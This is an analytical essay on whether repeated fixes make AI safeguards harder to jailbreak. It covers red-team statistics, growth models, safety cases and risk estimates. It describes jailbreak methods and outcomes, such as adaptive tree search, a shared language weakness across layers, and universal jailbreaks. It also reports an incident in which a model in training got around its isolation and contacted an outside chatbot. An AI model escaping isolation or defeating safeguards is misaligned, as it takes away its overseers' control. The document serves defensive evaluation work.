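Besides Amazon's reported jailbreak, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release. The claim got a good deal of attention, though Anthropic disputed it. Later in June, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a two-sentence post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, stated flatly that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. The post adds a respected name to the claim, but no evidence about what the model produced.

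Anthropic responded to all such claims in much the same way. On June 12 it said that the possible jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were either entirely benign responses or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model. On June 30 it classed every jailbreak reported so far as "minor", meaning they had reached into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, without unlocking the core harmful behaviour. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting new jailbreaks. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study new attacks, so it could have searched that data for earlier uses of Amazon's technique. Anthropic didn't say in the post whether it found any.

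Systematic tests show how well the model resists attacks better than these individual claims do. FAR.AI's prepared attacks produced no universal jailbreak, while Franco's adaptive tree search got harmful answers to about one request in twenty. Those requests covered more than cybersecurity, and a single harmful answer falls far short of a complete attack on a company's network. The two results are compatible, since Fable 5 would sometimes give a persistent attacker an answer it should have withheld, but there is no public evidence that anyone got unrestricted use of its hacking abilities.

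Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out one at the next severity level down. The AI Security Institute, which had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before that model's release, didn't get to test Fable 5.1 in advance, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

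## Whether a series of fixes makes a system safer

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a response to one reported attack. Developers make many such fixes over a product's life, and may present the series as evidence that the product is becoming safer. For example, OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, and that it retests the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

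The claim that a series of fixes makes a system safer depends on four premises: the system has a limited number of weaknesses, each fix removes one of them, no fix creates a new one, and attackers keep searching in the same way with the same skill. If all four are true, each fix leaves fewer weaknesses to find, and each new attack takes longer to find than the one before. None of these premises is fully true of AI safeguards, so a reader has to find out how far from true each one is.

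### A formula for running out of faults

Software engineers use formulas called reliability growth models to predict how many faults remain after a period of testing and repair. One of the simplest is from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. After *t* weeks of testing, the expected number of faults found is

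*a* × (1 − e<sup>−*bt*</sup>),

where *a* is the number of faults expected at the start and *b* is the rate at which testers find any one of them. Testers find new faults at a rate of *b* times the number still left, so discoveries slow down as the developer fixes more of them.

Suppose a safeguard system starts with 40 weaknesses, and testers have about a 5 percent chance of finding each one in a week's work (*b* = 0.05).

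| Weeks of testing | Found and fixed | Left | Expected wait for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | half a week |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 1.4 weeks |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 3.7 weeks |
| 60 | 38 | 2 | 10 weeks |

Engineers don't know *a* and *b* in advance, so they estimate them from the dates of the discoveries. This works only if the discoveries are slowing down. Suppose testers find weaknesses in weeks 3, 8, 14 and 19 of a 20-week test. The average date is week 11, and whenever the average falls in the second half of the test, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. Four discoveries are too few to prove that the number of weaknesses is unlimited, but there is no sign in these dates that testers are running out of weaknesses to find.

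The formula also treats all faults as equally easy to find, which they never are. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984) found that about a third of the faults in IBM's products were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A few common faults caused most of the failures. Customers gained a lot from the fixes for those and almost nothing from the rest, but attackers can deliberately search for the rare faults.

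### Whether the supply runs out

In the 2000s, security researchers argued about whether finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software leaves noticeably fewer to find. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, looked at how quickly people had found flaws in several operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. The data were consistent with a rate of discovery that had stayed constant for years. If the rate had stayed constant, fixing flaws was barely reducing the number left, and announcing them might do more harm than good, because criminals could attack everyone who hadn't yet installed the update.

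*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, for seven and a half years. The study separated flaws present at the start from those introduced by later code, and found strong statistical evidence that people reported the old flaws less often over time. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

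The two results conflict less than they seem to, because it takes years of data to tell a slow decline from no decline. Fixes were also unusually likely to add up in OpenBSD. At the end of the study, 61 percent of its code had been there unchanged since the beginning, so a flaw removed from that code stayed removed.

A language model doesn't stay the same for that long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so each model followed the last by eight to eleven weeks. If a model's weaknesses lasted as long as OpenBSD's old flaws, the developer would replace the model more than a dozen times before anyone found half of those weaknesses. Developers carry over their classifiers, training examples and lists of old attacks to each new model, but they have to check that the old fixes work on it.

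It is also unclear how to count the weaknesses in a language model. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, while a jailbreak works because of how a model responds to some region of an enormous space of possible prompts. We can count attack families instead, but nobody knows how many there are. If there are 50, fixing 40 cuts the rate of discovery by 80 percent, but if there are 10,000, it cuts the rate by only 0.4 percent.

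Rescorla's worry about slow updates mostly doesn't apply to AI services. When a company fixes a chatbot that runs on its own computers, every user gets the fix at once, and the attack stops working for everyone who copied it from the internet. A fix can therefore be worth making even if it hardly reduces the supply of weaknesses. Models that people can download don't have this advantage, because the developer can't change the copies they already have.

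### How much one fix removes

Google's security researchers have looked at how often attackers get around a fix by slightly changing an old attack. They count zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. Of the 24 zero-days in 2020, six were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that companies had already fixed. For the whole of 2022, 17 of 41 were variants, or 41 percent.

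These figures show that attackers found it worthwhile to study reported flaws and their fixes, which gave them a good idea of where to look for the next flaw. The figures are several years old and cover only attacks that somebody caught. They don't mean that 41 percent of fixes fail, because most flaws never lead to a known attack.

The Go program KataGo shows the same problem in an AI system. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack program trained to beat it that won more than 97 percent of their games. The attack program had learnt to set up a circular group of stones that KataGo misjudged, but it wasn't good at Go in general. A human player could learn to use the same tactic.

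KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that fix and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they repeated a cycle of training an attacker and then training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a version with a different type of neural network. Some of the fixes stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 percent of their games against the developers' fix, 81 percent against the version trained for nine rounds, and 78 percent against the new type of network.

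Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the circular attack. Each round had removed the variants the program had seen but left the underlying weakness in place. Go should be an easy case, because its rules are exact and nobody has to judge whether a move was harmful or whether blocking it would inconvenience an honest player.

OpenAI reports a better result for GPT-6 Astra. It tried the cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then systematic variations on known attacks, and neither produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. This suggests that its fixes covered more than the reported wordings. However, an attack that got useful advice but no working exploit would have counted as a failed attack. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found, and then fixed, more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits.

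### What a fix or a new version can add

Fixes go wrong quite often even in ordinary software. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, checked samples of fixes to four large operating systems and found that 15 to 24 percent were faulty. If one fix in five adds a new weakness, a developer needs about 50 fixes to clear 40 weaknesses, which is manageable, but if every fix adds one on average, the number of weaknesses never falls.

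A fix to an AI model often reaches customers in a new version that differs in many other ways. Franco's persuasion and tree-search attacks together succeeded in 5.8 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent against Fable 5 and 8.2 percent against Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, though the change of attacking program mentioned earlier may account for some of the difference.

The three models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 sometimes helped with exploits, ransomware and election interference, while both Fable models almost never did. Fable 5.1 was weak on psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded in 45.6 percent of attempts. A developer that checked only Opus 4.8's known weaknesses would have correctly found nearly all of them fixed, but would have missed the ones that appeared in Fable 5.1.

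Release order is a poor guide to a model's resistance within one company's range too. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On OpenAI's fixed list of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, Luna 87.5 percent and Sol 79.8 percent. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3 percent and Luna 73.8 percent. All three did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

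### When attackers improve

In the growth model, *b* stays the same for the whole test. Suppose the developer in the table has tested for 60 weeks and has two weaknesses left, so the next discovery should take about ten weeks. If a new attack program then searches ten times as fast, the expected wait falls to one week, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

Something like this happened to Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Human testers had fully beaten them only once in more than 3,700 hours of testing. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first automated attack to beat them.

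Testers also improve with experience. OpenAI uses the same private red-teaming firms for successive launches so that they learn its rules and safeguards and can build on their earlier attacks. Their improvement makes it harder to compare how long they need from one launch to the next. If a team is twice as skilled as last year but takes just as long to break the system, the system is now about twice as hard to break.

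### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of successive versions of one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, from the separate input and output classifiers to the one that uses the model's activations. Red teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five questions, and as universal if it got detailed answers to all eight.

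| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The rate of discovery fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last. The last system also refused slightly less ordinary traffic than the first, so Anthropic didn't achieve the improvement by blocking more of everything. This is good evidence of repeated improvement, and stronger than a list of closed reports, because people were free to invent new attacks against each system.

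But the numbers of vulnerabilities are small. Given how many attempts each system received, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 1 would have had about a 15 percent chance of occurring even if the final system had been no harder to break than the first. The evidence is stronger for the three later systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in about a million attempts. The chance of a gap that large with no real improvement is about 4.5 percent. So the later designs were probably better than the first, but we can't tell from the data whether the last was better than the two before it.

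The hours spent on each attack follow the same general trend, but less consistently. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the first system, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30.

Anthropic changed the payments and the questions as well as the classifiers before it tested the two-stage system, and the systems protected different Claude models. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of work.

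The gains came mostly from design changes, such as the move to an exchange classifier. KataGo's nine rounds suggest that redesigning a safeguard is more likely to work than adding each reported prompt to a training set.

### The forty-fold rise in expert effort

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the best-known figure in favour of repeated fixing, a 40-fold rise in the time experts needed to break a model. The Institute tested two models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Finding one took ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

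The ten minutes and the seven hours measure different kinds of work. On the older model, the expert spent ten minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and it succeeded on 98 percent of requests. On the newer one, the expert had to invent an attack, which took seven hours and succeeded on 89 percent. The older model might also have withstood an expert for some hours if nobody had published a working attack. Blocking public attacks is still a real gain, especially since most attackers couldn't invent a new one, but the 40-fold difference in time doesn't show that the newer model has 40 times fewer weaknesses.

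The Institute doesn't name the two models in the 40-fold comparison or say whether one company made both. It also found that one recent model took more than ten times as long to break as another company's recent model on the same subject. If different companies made the two models in the 40-fold comparison, some of the rise is because one company had invested heavily in safeguards and the other hadn't.

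Progress was much slower outside biology, and newer, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the improvements to some developers' efforts, including extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. This supports the case for fixing, but only for companies that do this work and on the subjects where they do it.

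### OpenAI's three rounds in 2026

The Institute's tests of OpenAI's models are the closest thing to a public series of tests on one company's cybersecurity safeguards. In April 2026 the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to OpenAI, the attack worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but it misconfigured the version it gave the Institute, so the Institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked.

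Other outside testers did attack the final version, and it blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed earlier in their campaigns. That is evidence that OpenAI had fixed those particular attacks. But no test measured how long the Institute, which had needed six hours before, would need against the final version.

The Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after the Institute reported its jailbreaks. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, without any apparent loss of ability. If OpenAI's fixes had been noticeably reducing the number of jailbreaks left to find, later rounds should have taken much longer or found nothing.

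The Institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the rules that model applies, and the classifiers' decisions as they were made. An ordinary attacker has none of this access and would need more time. But the access doesn't explain why the Institute kept finding new attacks, because it had the same access throughout and OpenAI knew what it was defending against. "Often within hours" is also too vague to show a trend, since it would be true of a system that took two hours to break in the first round and nine in the last.

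The results for GPT-6 Astra in September look better. OpenAI found no old jailbreak that had started working again to any important extent, and four private firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. However, the criteria had changed. For GPT-5.6, the firms mainly looked for attacks that got forbidden answers to several test requests, and OpenAI then tried these attacks on longer tasks. For Astra, an attack also had to leave the model able to do the work well, which many attacks don't.

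OpenAI's account of how outsiders tried to jailbreak Astra doesn't mention the Institute. The Institute had broken both earlier models, so the series lacks the result that would have been the most informative. OpenAI's fixed list of attacks can't replace that result, because attack programs wrote its cybersecurity prompts to defeat the earlier models. GPT-5.5 refused 57 percent of those prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, far fewer than Astra. Still, half of the prompts came from a program whose attacks OpenAI hadn't used for training, so Astra had learnt more than the style of one attacker.

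### Fixing when nobody is searching

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software four times between February 2024 and December 2025. The cars had hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, a telephone pole, and various gates and chains, and they had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. These recalls were software updates, which can be incomplete just like fixes for jailbreaks. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars were still passing its buses illegally after an update. But the situations that the cars still mishandle come up by chance in ordinary traffic. Once Waymo has dealt with the common ones, the rest are rare, so the total risk can fall even if there are always more strange situations to fix. Waymo can also measure the fall by counting accidents per mile. A developer of AI safeguards can't rely on the remaining weaknesses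 staying rare in use, because attackers search for them.

### How to read a series

The number of fixes is very weak evidence of whether a system has become safer, since a long list may mean that the developer works hard or that the system breaks easily. It is more useful to record how much work equally skilled testers needed to break the system again after each fix.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
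|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A: hours to a universal jailbreak | 2 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| System B: hours to a universal jailbreak | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Both developers can truthfully say that they have fixed every jailbreak reported to them. After the first round, B looked three times as hard to break as A, but by the fourth, A took almost seven times as long to break as B.

A's increase is probably more than luck. If breaks came at random at a constant rate, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that the last of the four would take at least 40 of the 54 hours, as it did here. The increase is also too steep to come from removing equally hidden weaknesses one at a time. Even if A had started with only four, the expected time to the next break would have risen fourfold by the last round, but the actual time rose twentyfold. Either the weaknesses that were easiest to find were removed first,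 or some of the fixes removed several at once. Either way, A's developer has reason to keep making fixes.

B's fixes may all have worked, since testers had to find another attack each time, but finding one took no longer than before. If all four breaks belong to one attack family, the fixes have been too narrow, and B's developer needs to change the design to deal with the whole family. If they belong to four unrelated families, there are probably many more, and a fifth fix of the same kind will achieve about as much as the first four. Limiting who can use the dangerous abilities would do more good in that case.

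Four numbers are a small sample, and the conclusion about A depends mostly on the last one. If the time to a break is random in the way the growth model assumes, one break after 40 hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from 11 to about 1,600 hours. Several teams working separately in each round would narrow this range greatly. The record should include teams that find nothing before their time runs out, listed as "more than 60 hours" or whatever the limit was.

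A's series could also rise without any improvement in the safeguards. The best testers may have left after the second round. The developer may have given later teams less information, or stopped counting attacks that make the model less capable. If one team does every round, it may have run out of ideas, even though a newcomer would break the system in an afternoon. Or the developer may have widened what it blocks until the system refuses a tenth of legitimate requests, so the record should include the false-positive rate next to the hours.

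B's flat series could hide real progress. Its testers may have had better attack programs each time, or learnt how the safeguards work from their own earlier successes. The product may also have changed. If B's developer added a web browser and a code editor between rounds, attackers had more ways to attack the system, and the safeguards would have had to improve for the result to stay at six hours.

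The best check is to keep the old version and have each new team attack it too. Suppose A's first team broke the original version in 2 hours, while the latest team needs 20 hours to break the original and 40 to break the latest version. The latest team is then much slower than the first, and the fixes have made A about twice as hard to break, not 20 times. Suppose B's latest team breaks B's original version in half an hour. B has then become twelve times as hard to break, and its testers have improved by the same factor.

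This comparison is fair only if the teams haven't seen the attacks that worked on the old version. Otherwise they will break that version in minutes, as the Institute's expert did with a public attack. Half of the teams should also start with the old version and half with the new one, since what they learn from the first will help them with the second. The developer has to pay to test a system it no longer sells, but without that test it can't tell whether a better result came from a better safeguard or a weaker team.

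## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After testing a safeguard system and fixing what it can, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. That decision depends on how often attacks succeed, which tests show, but also on how much harm the successful ones would do and how quickly the developer could stop them.

### A simple estimate

For one kind of harm, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, the expected harm in a year is roughly

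capable attackers × attempts by each × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then being able to complete the harm × chance that nobody stops it in time × harm per completed attack.

Capable attackers are people who want to cause this harm and could succeed with the model's help. An attempt is a whole campaign, including all its prompts and accounts, so the failure rate for single prompts is the wrong number to use.

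The ranges in this table are invented. The last column gives the yearly harm when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 50 | 200 | 800 | $15 million to $240 million |
| Attempts by each | 2 | 4 | 8 | $30 million to $120 million |
| Attempt gets past the safeguards | 1% | 5% | 25% | $12 million to $300 million |
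| Attacker can then complete the harm | 5% | 10% | 20% | $30 million to $120 million |
| Nobody stops it in time | 30% | 50% | 80% | $36 million to $96 million |
| Harm per completed attack | $1 million | $30 million | $1 billion | $2 million to $2 billion |

With every input at its middle value, 200 attackers make 800 attempts, 40 of which get past the safeguards. Four of those could complete the harm, and two do, which costs $60 million.

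The size of the harm accounts for two thirds of the uncertainty about the yearly harm. This assumes that each range is a 90 percent interval, and that the inputs vary independently and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under those assumptions, the yearly harm lies between about $1 million and $4 billion. Even if testers could measure the chance of getting past the safeguards perfectly, and it turned out to be 5 percent, the range would only narrow to between $1.3 million and $3 billion.

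The average over all these possibilities is about $1.6 billion, more than 25 times the middle estimate, because the rare bad combinations are so expensive. Residual risk means expected harm, so the average is the right figure to use. A developer that reports only the middle estimate greatly understates the risk.

Better safeguards are still worth having. Cutting the chance that an attack gets past them from 5% to 1% divides the expected harm by five, even if the other inputs are uncertain.

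In practice the inputs don't vary independently. When somebody publishes a working jailbreak, more people try it and more of them succeed. If the number of attackers rises to 800 and their chance of getting past the safeguards rises to 25 percent, the middle estimate becomes $1.2 billion a year. The additional harm is about $22 million if the developer stops the attack within a week, and $285 million if that takes three months.

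### When layers fail together

Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, and each layer misses 5 percent of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.0125 percent of attacks (0.05<sup>3</sup>) get through all three.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a language that none of the layers handles well. The 0.5 percent of attacks that use this language get past every layer. The other misses, 4.5 percent at each layer, are still independent and add about 0.045<sup>3</sup>, or 0.009 percent. In total, about 0.51 percent of attacks get through, roughly 40 times as many as before.

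A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, cutting successful attacks per million only from about 5,090 to 5,000. If all misses were independent, it would cut them from 125 to about 6.

An adaptive attacker looks for a weakness that all the layers share, because one trick then defeats every layer. In this example, 98 percent of successful attacks work because of the language, so an attacker who succeeds once has very probably found the weakness. They can then translate every later request into the same language and succeed nearly every time, even though the developer's average failure rate is still 0.51 percent.

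Layers can fail for the same reason even if they share no software. If a developer's policy treats code repair as harmless, the developer will train the model to help with repairs and the classifier to allow them, so an attacker who asks for a repair gets past both. Layers that use different kinds of information are less likely to fail together. If one layer checks identity and another reads only the prompt's text, a stolen identity can work only against the first and an unusual language only against the second.

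To find shared causes of failure, a developer can send the same attacks to each layer separately and record which ones each layer misses. If three layers each miss 500 of 10,000 attacks, and their misses are independent, only about one attack should get past all three. If 51 do, somebody should read them and work out what they have in common.

Published results rarely allow this check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that the model gave unsafe answers to 5.7 percent of its most severe biology prompts, and that the monitoring system missed 5.2 percent of a set of difficult biology cases. (In cybersecurity, the monitoring system missed 19.4 percent.) If the two biology rates applied to the same attacks, and the model and the monitoring system failed independently, about 0.3 percent of the attacks would get past both. If their failures were related, the figure could be anywhere from zero to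 5.2 percent.

### What a safety case contains

A risk estimate needs reasons for each input, and some industries require companies to set out these reasons in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that the safeguards prevent misuse.

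*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer. It covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Several smaller claims support the main claim that the AI assistant doesn't increase expected harm by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

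| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| The test requests represent what such novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The testers are at least as capable as the novices, with as many resources | The developer hires skilled testers, pays them well for each success and gives them information about the safeguards |
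| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that poisoned training data and deliberate deception by the model are unlikely here |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's own policy, and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove them |

The tests measure how long it takes to get dangerous requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of answers against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Banning a tester's account would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves the account open and adds the time the tester would have lost to each ban. A separate team measures this time by trying to get around the identity checks.

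The developer then calculates the yearly risk as

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. In this model, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. If an attacker without safeguards in the way would send *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

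*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

For example, suppose a project needs 60 answers from the assistant at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes 90 days. The project now takes 120 days instead of 30. If 20 percent of novices would work on it for 30 days but only 2 percent for 120, the safeguards prevent 90 percent of these projects. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, leaving only the harm the assistant adds.

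Much of the evidence in this case is expert judgement or a promise by the developer. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious values. The case also leaves out skilled criminal groups and governments, which are important attackers in cybersecurity. Its main advantage is that critics can see which claim to dispute. For instance, someone who thinks the testers were too weak can see how much of the conclusion depends on them.

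### Whether the fix arrives in time

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people search for attacks, so the imaginary developer keeps testing while the product is in use. It retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. If it forecasts that the risk will rise above the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

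To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. Novices still needed time to finish their projects, so the risk didn't cross the threshold for three months, which left the developer two months to spare.

Those three months depend on the example's inputs, and they are too generous because the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A public jailbreak would probably attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues also say that one month is too slow if an attacker can do large-scale harm within days, and that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough. They leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

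A month is realistic for some fixes. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier 19 days after its suspension, though it was offline throughout. Other attacks may last far longer. If Kuszmar's account is right, the Inception prompts still worked on Claude more than a year and a half after CERT/CC described the jailbreak. A developer that claims it can respond within a month should publish how long its previous fixes took, measured from the first report to a successful retest.

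### OpenAI's safety cases and its chain of steps

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar approach for training, where the main concern is what a model might do on its own. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

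OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers a model from research through use by staff to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. During training, when OpenAI can't yet be sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's training, classifiers and later investigation of accounts.

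The report also describes an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job until two and a half hours after that. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person or an automated system still has to give the order. An estimate of response time should therefore include any delay between detecting the activity and stopping it.

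OpenAI's central argument about misuse by customers is that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one bad answer in biology, because an attacker would probably need repeated help, and refusals and bans would keep interrupting the work. In cybersecurity, it concentrates on intrusions into industrial control systems, attacks that spread by themselves through widely used software, and multibillion-dollar bank intrusions, all of which take many steps.

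Each step gives the developer another chance to detect and stop the project. If that chance is 20 percent at each of ten steps, only 11 percent of projects reach the end. But a universal jailbreak that also gets past the monitoring system lowers the chance at every step. If that chance falls to 1 percent per step, 90 percent of projects reach the end. The AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, so the argument depends heavily on safeguards that don't read the conversation for harmful content, such as identity checks, and on obstacles outside the model, such as the bank's defences.

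### The demand for zero jailbreaks

In June 2026, while Fable 5 was suspended, White House officials reportedly told Anthropic that it had to block all jailbreaks before the model could return. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) attributes the story to *Wired*.

The demand has some advantages. It is simple, and it doesn't require the government to trust a company's own rating of how serious a jailbreak is. It also makes sense for a capability so dangerous that a single successful jailbreak would be unacceptable.

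Security experts told the press that nobody can build a perfect safeguard. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical connections that unusual prompts can influence in unexpected ways, so a developer can't lock away a list of forbidden topics. According to Park, security researchers compare the task to fixing every bug in a program before anyone attacks it. The experts' view doesn't depend on Vassilev's disputed theorem. Even if a perfect safeguard existed, testers couldn't confirm it, because after 1,000 independent campaigns without a success, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent.

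A standard of zero jailbreaks also treats them all alike, whether they reveal a bread recipe or a way into a hospital's network. The surest way to meet it is to have the model refuse nearly everything. Park adds that researchers have broken models from all the major developers, so the standard would either stop the industry or encourage companies to document safety they haven't achieved.

The government apparently accepted less, since it let Fable 5 return with a classifier that, as Poireault reports, doesn't always block even the original technique. The United States also had no general rule behind the demand. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the president's June order on testing models before release was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system.

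Defense One (2026) reports that the security professionals who wrote to the government about Fable 5 wanted a more predictable process, with democratic rule-making and transparent enforcement that gives companies appropriate time to fix problems. Some also argued that restrictions mainly hurt defenders. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* quotes Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, saying that adversaries must be assumed to have frontier models or earlier ones that are nearly as powerful. This is a good argument against restricting help that attackers can get elsewhere, but it is weak when no other available model has the restricted capability.

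Developers generally aim to make attacks difficult. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it wants attackers to need a lot of time and effort to find them. This protects against people who would give up, which is also how safeguards work in Clymer and colleagues' model. It works less well once somebody publishes an attack, because others can then use it without having to find it themselves. A developer that relies on this difficulty therefore also needs to detect new attacks quickly.

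Critics of this approach would withhold a capability when one successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people, and society will accept at most one expected death a year from such attacks. The yearly chance of success then can't exceed one in a million. Even if there were only one serious attempt a year, the developer would need three million independent test campaigns without a success to support that claim. No red team can run that many realistic campaigns, so the developer would have to rely on other evidence.

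An average can also hide the difference between many small harms and one disaster. A thousand incidents that cost $1 million each have the same expected cost as a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, but insurance and repairs can deal with the smaller incidents much better than with the disaster.

Withholding a capability also has drawbacks, since researchers and defenders lose it and another company may release it anyway. A developer can also withhold only part of it. According to the company's system card, even OpenAI's vetted users don't get the highest-risk kinds of help. The critics have the better argument when harm is fast and irreversible and a few answers are enough to cause it. For slower harms that take many steps, a developer can make a reasonable case for release if it can show that it notices and stops attacks in time.

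### When to release, restrict or withdraw

Companies already have rules for these decisions, but the rules leave a lot to judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with High capability in a dangerous field until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the next level, Critical, needs such safeguards during development too. An internal safety group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, who can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

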